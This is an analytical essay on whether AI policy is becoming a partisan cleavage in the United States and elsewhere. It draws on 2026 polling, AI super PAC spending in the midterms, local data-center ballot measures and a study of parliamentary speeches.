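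Some of the change is real. Reason argues that nobody would have named data centers as the top issue in 2024, so even 3 percent is an increase. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the year. Republican opposition to local data centers also appears to have risen, from 38 percent in Annenberg's survey to a majority in the exit polls that CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes. But Annenberg let people answer "neither", and a third of Republicans did. Of the Republicans who took a side, 58 percent were already opposed in early spring. If the exit polls offered no middle option, that difference could explain much of the apparent rise.

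CBS News found that most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue mattered less to them than their party did.

### Which party they trust

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. Similarly, in an earlier NBC News poll from March, 33 percent of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI and 24 percent saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

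The Fox News poll looks more partisan. Nearly everybody chose a party, with 51 percent choosing the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, and 84 percent of Republicans chose their own. When a question makes it hard to answer "neither", people who distrust both parties on AI tend to choose the party they would choose on any other issue.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said yes, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap is about three times as large as any in the table above, though the subject is still AI regulation. On the economy, the gap was 75 points, and fewer people thought the two would have done about the same (11 percent, against 24 percent on AI). AI is therefore less partisan than older issues, but voters treat it as partisan once a question names the politicians.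 This fits Kling's prediction that the parties will absorb the issue.

Voters may already be more divided over data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power released the poll, so there is reason for some caution about the number, but it fits what CBS News found about how opponents of data centers voted.

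### Looking for a social base

A cleavage needs a social base, and occupation is the obvious candidate because AI threatens some jobs more than others. In *The Politics of AI*, the economists Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis test part of this idea with data from Gallup's panel of American workers. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for education. When they also compared workers within the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI more than Democrats.

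Work therefore explains who uses AI, but it does not explain the parties' opinions very well. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* finds that the people who use AI tools most are more optimistic. If use at work decided which side people took, Democrats would be friendlier to AI than Republicans, but they are more hostile.

Bloom and Makridis found a new party gap in the fear of losing a job to AI. It had reached 4.2 points by early 2026, and workers' jobs and skills did not account for it. Annenberg found a larger gap in the same months. Among people who were working, about half of Democrats and three in ten Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap did not necessarily grow. But because it appeared suddenly and has little to do with people's jobs, it looks more like partisanship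 than an occupational divide.

Another study found signs of the same sorting in the United States and Canada. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Sophie Borwein and four colleagues asked about 6,000 adults how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. Using latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, they identified four sets of beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat favored policies to delay or stop job losses, including bans on some systems, while optimists preferred education and retraining. These beliefs tended to match people's existing political preferences, although the method did not use politics to form the groups.

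Polls conflict on how age affects views of AI, so age is a poor basis for a political divide. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. But an earlier Fox News poll found that voters over 65 were more likely than younger voters to think AI was moving too fast, and YouGov found younger adults slightly more content with the pace. Sex and income look like better candidates. Women were more cautious than men in both Fox polls that asked about speed. In the April poll, 54 percent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more liked AI, compared with 43 percent of all voters, while 60 percent of women without a college degree disliked it. This could become a class divide, though it would suit the AI populists better than the safety advocates.

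The best comparative evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented policies that differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Varying these features separately let Lundgren and Tallberg measure how much each one changed people's choices.

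Safety made a policy 12 points more likely to win than innovation did, about four times the effect of either other feature. People preferred safety in all seven countries, although the Chinese result was not statistically significant. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices, and occupation had no significant effect on support for regulation in general. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else, but they still preferred it.

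This seems to conflict with the partisan sorting that Borwein and her colleagues found. But the two studies measured different things, and people who agree that AI needs safety rules can disagree about whether it will take their jobs. An average across seven countries can also hide a party gap in one of them. The "safety" in the experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so preferring it doesn't imply wanting to stop the most powerful systems. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference, which is awkward for PauseAI's proposed treaty.

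### Looking for an identity

Pollsters have mostly asked people about AI rather than about the two camps, so the evidence on whether voters identify with either camp is indirect. People who identify with a political side usually share several of its opinions, so an accelerationist would probably both like AI and think the government regulates it too much.

Hardly anyone in Annenberg's survey fits that description. Of the 84 respondents who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, only 4 percent thought the government had regulated it too much, while 43 percent thought it had regulated too little. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 12 percent thought there had been too much regulation. The group of enthusiasts is small, but their answers give no sign that accelerationist views are common among the public.

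Far more people agree with safety advocates than with accelerationists, but few treat that agreement as part of their identity. Most voters who expect AI to cause human extinction do not rank AI among their main concerns. The Foundation for American Innovation also asked voters whether economic disruption or loss of human control worried them more, and they leaned toward economic disruption. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be worried about layoffs, and an AI populist could recruit them as easily as PauseAI could.

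Loyalty to Trump predicts opinions on AI more clearly than either camp's ideas do. In POLITICO's May poll, 55 percent of MAGA voters thought his administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead in AI, compared with 43 percent of his other voters and 26 percent of Harris voters. His non-MAGA voters were also more likely than MAGA voters to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, by 51 percent to 42 percent.

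## Do parties and elections divide this way?

In 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from making AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Trump White House then tried to put it into a defense bill, and when that failed too, it ordered the Justice Department to take action against states that had passed such laws. Trahan (2026) recounts these events in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* to urge her fellow Democrats in Congress to do more. But Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House at the time, so the dispute was largely among Republicans.

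The senators probably agreed less than the vote suggests. Legislators often join a side that has clearly won, and House Republicans could support an enormous bill without caring about one clause in it. Still, a ban on state laws was the accelerationists' main demand in Washington, and almost no Republican senator would defend it in a recorded vote. The administration argued that even basic rules would hand America's lead to China. Trahan replies that California's law on advanced AI has been in force since January and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there, though that is less than a year of evidence.

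The parties in Congress have similar average positions on most AI questions. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. They differed widely only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The averages alone cannot show whether each party has committed supporters and opponents who balance out, as on a cross-cutting issue, or whether most members sit near the middle because few have thought about the issue.

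### Builders on both sides

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic whatever its rivals did. Altman and Musk said the same day that they shared his concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because he expected it to let China overtake the United States.

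*Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the three men run Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the models that the United States is racing China with. They had support among their staff, since 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter in July asking the government to develop ways to pace AI. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the fear of runaway AI, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). At the end of September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on internal and external reviews and praised their "self-policing".

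The AI debate no longer divides neatly into builders and critics. That division seemed clearer in 2023, because the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the pause letter. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes many perspectives instead of two opposing sides. Business interests only partly explain who takes which position. Nvidia sells more chips when companies train more models, and David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, suggested that Altman and Amodei were afraid of lawsuits over cyberattacks. But Meta could face such lawsuits too, and Zuckerberg did not join Altman and Amodei.

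An executive can ask for a slowdown without being a pause advocate. PauseAI wants a binding treaty, whereas a company can slow down by itself, and Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and do so without asking anybody's permission. A person can consistently favor voluntary restraint by companies and oppose restraint by law. This may explain how OpenAI's chief executive could ask for a slowdown while its president, Greg Brockman, was paying for a campaign against state AI laws. Amodei's proposal is closer to the safety advocates' position, since he also wants international cooperation and an antitrust waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety, both of which only governments can provide.

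### What the super PACs bought

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Its main opponent, Public First, wants binding rules for the most advanced developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, so a company that builds advanced AI paid for much of the campaign to regulate it.

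Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The AI populists had their own groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which concentrated on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy.

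Gage puts spending at $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups together. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups, including nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. The lower figures cover what super PACs reported spending on races.

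The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not reject Bores's position.

AI super PACs also appealed to loyalties unrelated to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an ad by Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The advertisers would have had less need for these appeals if voters had identified with a side in the AI dispute.

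Because both networks supported candidates from both parties, the November results allow a rough test of whether voters chose by AI policy or by party. Within each party, one network's candidates should have done better than the other's if voters chose by AI policy, and about equally well if they chose by party. The table covers the general-election candidates Gage names, without the safe seats that made up the rest of Leading the Future's wins.

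| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Public First won five of its nine races and Leading the Future won one of four, mainly because more of Public First's candidates were Democrats. The two networks did about equally badly with Republicans. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whose opponent was an independent. These numbers are tiny, and some of the races are weak evidence, since San Francisco was never going to choose a Republican over Public First's candidate, Scott Wiener. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one of Leading the Future's races as competitive, the South Carolina Senate race, where the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham and lost.

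The race in Florida's 25th district came closest to a direct contest between the networks. According to Gage, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Voters who put AI safety first had a reason to choose the Republican if they trusted Public First's judgment. Moskowitz won, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Most voters probably did not know which network backed which candidate, so the result is better evidence that AI did little to move voters across party lines than of what they wanted from AI policy.

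Musk also put party first. He had endorsed Amodei's concerns in September, but *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma, 2026), an article in a newsletter hostile to him, reports that he spent $446 million to elect Republicans. That is about six times what Gage counts for all the AI super PACs. One ad by Musk's group showed Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat supported by Public First, beside a hammer and sickle.

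### The populists' record and the data-center votes

The AI populists had the best record. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance five, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that nobody can easily separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

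A perfect record proves little here. If each of the nine Republicans had an 80 percent chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose with probability 0.8⁹, or about one time in seven. A national wave moves many races in the same direction, which makes a clean sweep more likely. Groups can also raise their success rates by choosing races their candidates are likely to win. White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC boasted of a success rate of about 92 percent, but had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

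Two of the ten cases are more interesting than the others. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, so either the populists beat a much richer opponent there, or perhaps outside money mattered little on either side. A Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, but one race is not enough to show that voters were punishing him over AI.

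Newsweek's scorecard has a similar problem. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated the day after the election, 13 were AI boosters. But Republicans in Congress lean toward the boosters on data centers anyway, so this is weaker evidence than it would be if boosters had been rare among Republicans in close races. Interpreting the count would require knowing how often similar Republicans with skeptical records survived.

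The local ballot measures are better evidence because voters could decide a question about data centers without also choosing a party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes reporting on Edgewater, Florida, where voters added a data-center ban to the city's charter, and on Perry, Ohio, where they restricted companies seeking tax breaks.

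Such measures mostly reach the ballot where people are already angry, so a rate of 40 in 41 does not represent the whole country. They also let voters disagree with their party without leaving it. Missouri voters did this in 2024, when they approved a constitutional right to abortion and gave Trump a large majority on the same day. Opposition to data centers can therefore cut across party lines on a local ballot and still have little effect on who wins a seat in Congress.

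Hashim takes much the same view in Transformer. He thinks AI decided some local races and ballot measures but few votes elsewhere. Others think AI mattered more. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* (2026) attributes their victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. These views can be reconciled, because anger about data centers could have added to the Democrats' lead without changing many results. Exit polls suggest that the cost of living had already created that lead.

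Politicians were dividing by party on data centers. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to reporting that Merchant quotes. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reports that Trump said communities that reject data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Many of those communities had voted for him, so he may have made it harder for them to both support him and oppose data centers.

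### Parliaments outside the United States

The American parties could be unusual. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) looked for a pattern in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches that used them. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. They also used it to record whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it.

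The model did not receive the speaker's party, although a speech can reveal it. Chueri and Törnberg compared the model's choices with a human coder's on 538 speeches, and the two agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. On 190 speeches that included many borderline cases, agreement with a second coder fell to 85.8 percent.

To compare parties across countries, they estimated models of the form

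logit(p) = constant + year + party family + country + individual party

where p is the share of a party's relevant speeches that contain a given position, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The country term matters because politicians in some countries, such as Spain, talk more about threats whatever their party.

Support for adoption and investment, which Chueri and Törnberg call enablement, made up 55.2 percent of the responses speakers proposed. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation for workers 2.3 percent. Parties' positions followed the left-right divide quite closely. Radical-left parties described AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view, while liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of theirs. Social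 democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often but leaned toward enablement. Greens worried more about threats and split evenly between regulation and enablement.

The radical right fits poorly with the idea of a new divide. Its voters include many workers whose jobs are exposed to automation, so its politicians had a reason to attack AI, but they mostly sided with the mainstream right and talked about competitiveness and national strength. In the United States, Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, found that the alliance between populist Republicans and the labor left still held in September. Chueri and Törnberg found no general counterpart to this alliance abroad.

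Their results also differ from those of Lundgren and Tallberg, who found that voters' left-right ideology made no difference to their choice between safety and innovation. The 33 parliaments include those of six of the seven countries in that survey. So outside the United States, politicians may be more divided by left and right over AI than their voters are. Saunders expects something close to the reverse in the United States.

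The comparison is limited because Chueri and Törnberg studied AI and work and did not measure positions on catastrophic risk. Copyright and the protection of creative workers and media were the largest topic within "regulation", at 36.1 percent. A politician who wants to protect illustrators from image generators may have no opinion on a pause. Speeches about AI and work also still made up less than 1 percent of parliamentary debate in 2026, so many parties have hardly had to choose a position.

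### Whether partisan allies help

Safety advocates disagree about how to respond to the partisan results. Some fear that working with partisan groups will polarize the issue, and that funders who support one party's organizations will alienate the other. In the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) accepts that a more hostile right would be bad but doubts that partisan support for a popular cause makes the right more hostile. For example, garrison argues that Trump backed down on tariffs and on the deployment of federal agents in Minneapolis because Democrats attacked him over unpopular policies. And when Sanders criticized Flock's license plate cameras, many right-wing users said they disliked him but agreed.

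Since Trump will probably be president for two more years and could do more than anyone else to bring about a pause, garrison wants to draw as much attention to AI as possible through anyone with a large audience. This includes right-wing groups, which garrison would also fund. The question for garrison is whether to accept partisan help, and he does not suggest that safety advocates give up on either party.

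These examples show that partisan criticism can work, but garrison chose them because it worked. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. Republican and Democratic voters were much closer on it in the 1990s than they were after Al Gore and other Democrats made it their cause, although many climate measures stayed popular. The argument depends on salience as well as popularity, so it fits data centers and electricity bills better than the risk of extinction.

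The election may have settled part of the dispute. Public First tried to build support in both parties, but most of its Republican candidates lost, so it now has more allies among Democrats. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI early in 2027, with Democrats needing only a few Republican votes in the Senate. Trahan is revising a bill she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte so that the government could order a company to pause a model if the company failed to control a catastrophic risk. If the bill passes mostly with Democratic votes, Republicans could come to see safety rules as a Democratic policy.

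The Democrats, however, are divided on AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe progressives who favor moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly Democrats who would rather negotiate benefits for communities near data centers, and others who follow the safety lobby or want to begin with disclosure rules. One party insider told them, "There is no plan." Tomorrow Together has begun an effort to shape the party's answer to voters' concerns before 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). When a party absorbs a new issue, its factions usually compete like this to define its position.

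Bartolini and Mair's third test is organization, and both camps now have groups that intend to last beyond one election. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million and promised to return in 2028, and Public First is staying too. But a super PAC needs only donors, whereas the unions and churches that sustained older cleavages tied millions of ordinary members to a side. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future a total of $75 million, and Public First relies heavily on Anthropic, so a few people could close either network by ending their support. Separate arms for Democrats and Republicans are a sensible way to win votes in Congress, but they do little to give voters a side to join. The teachers' unions that help to fund Guardrails Alliance are closer to the older model, but they were part of the Democratic coalition long before the dispute over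 AI.
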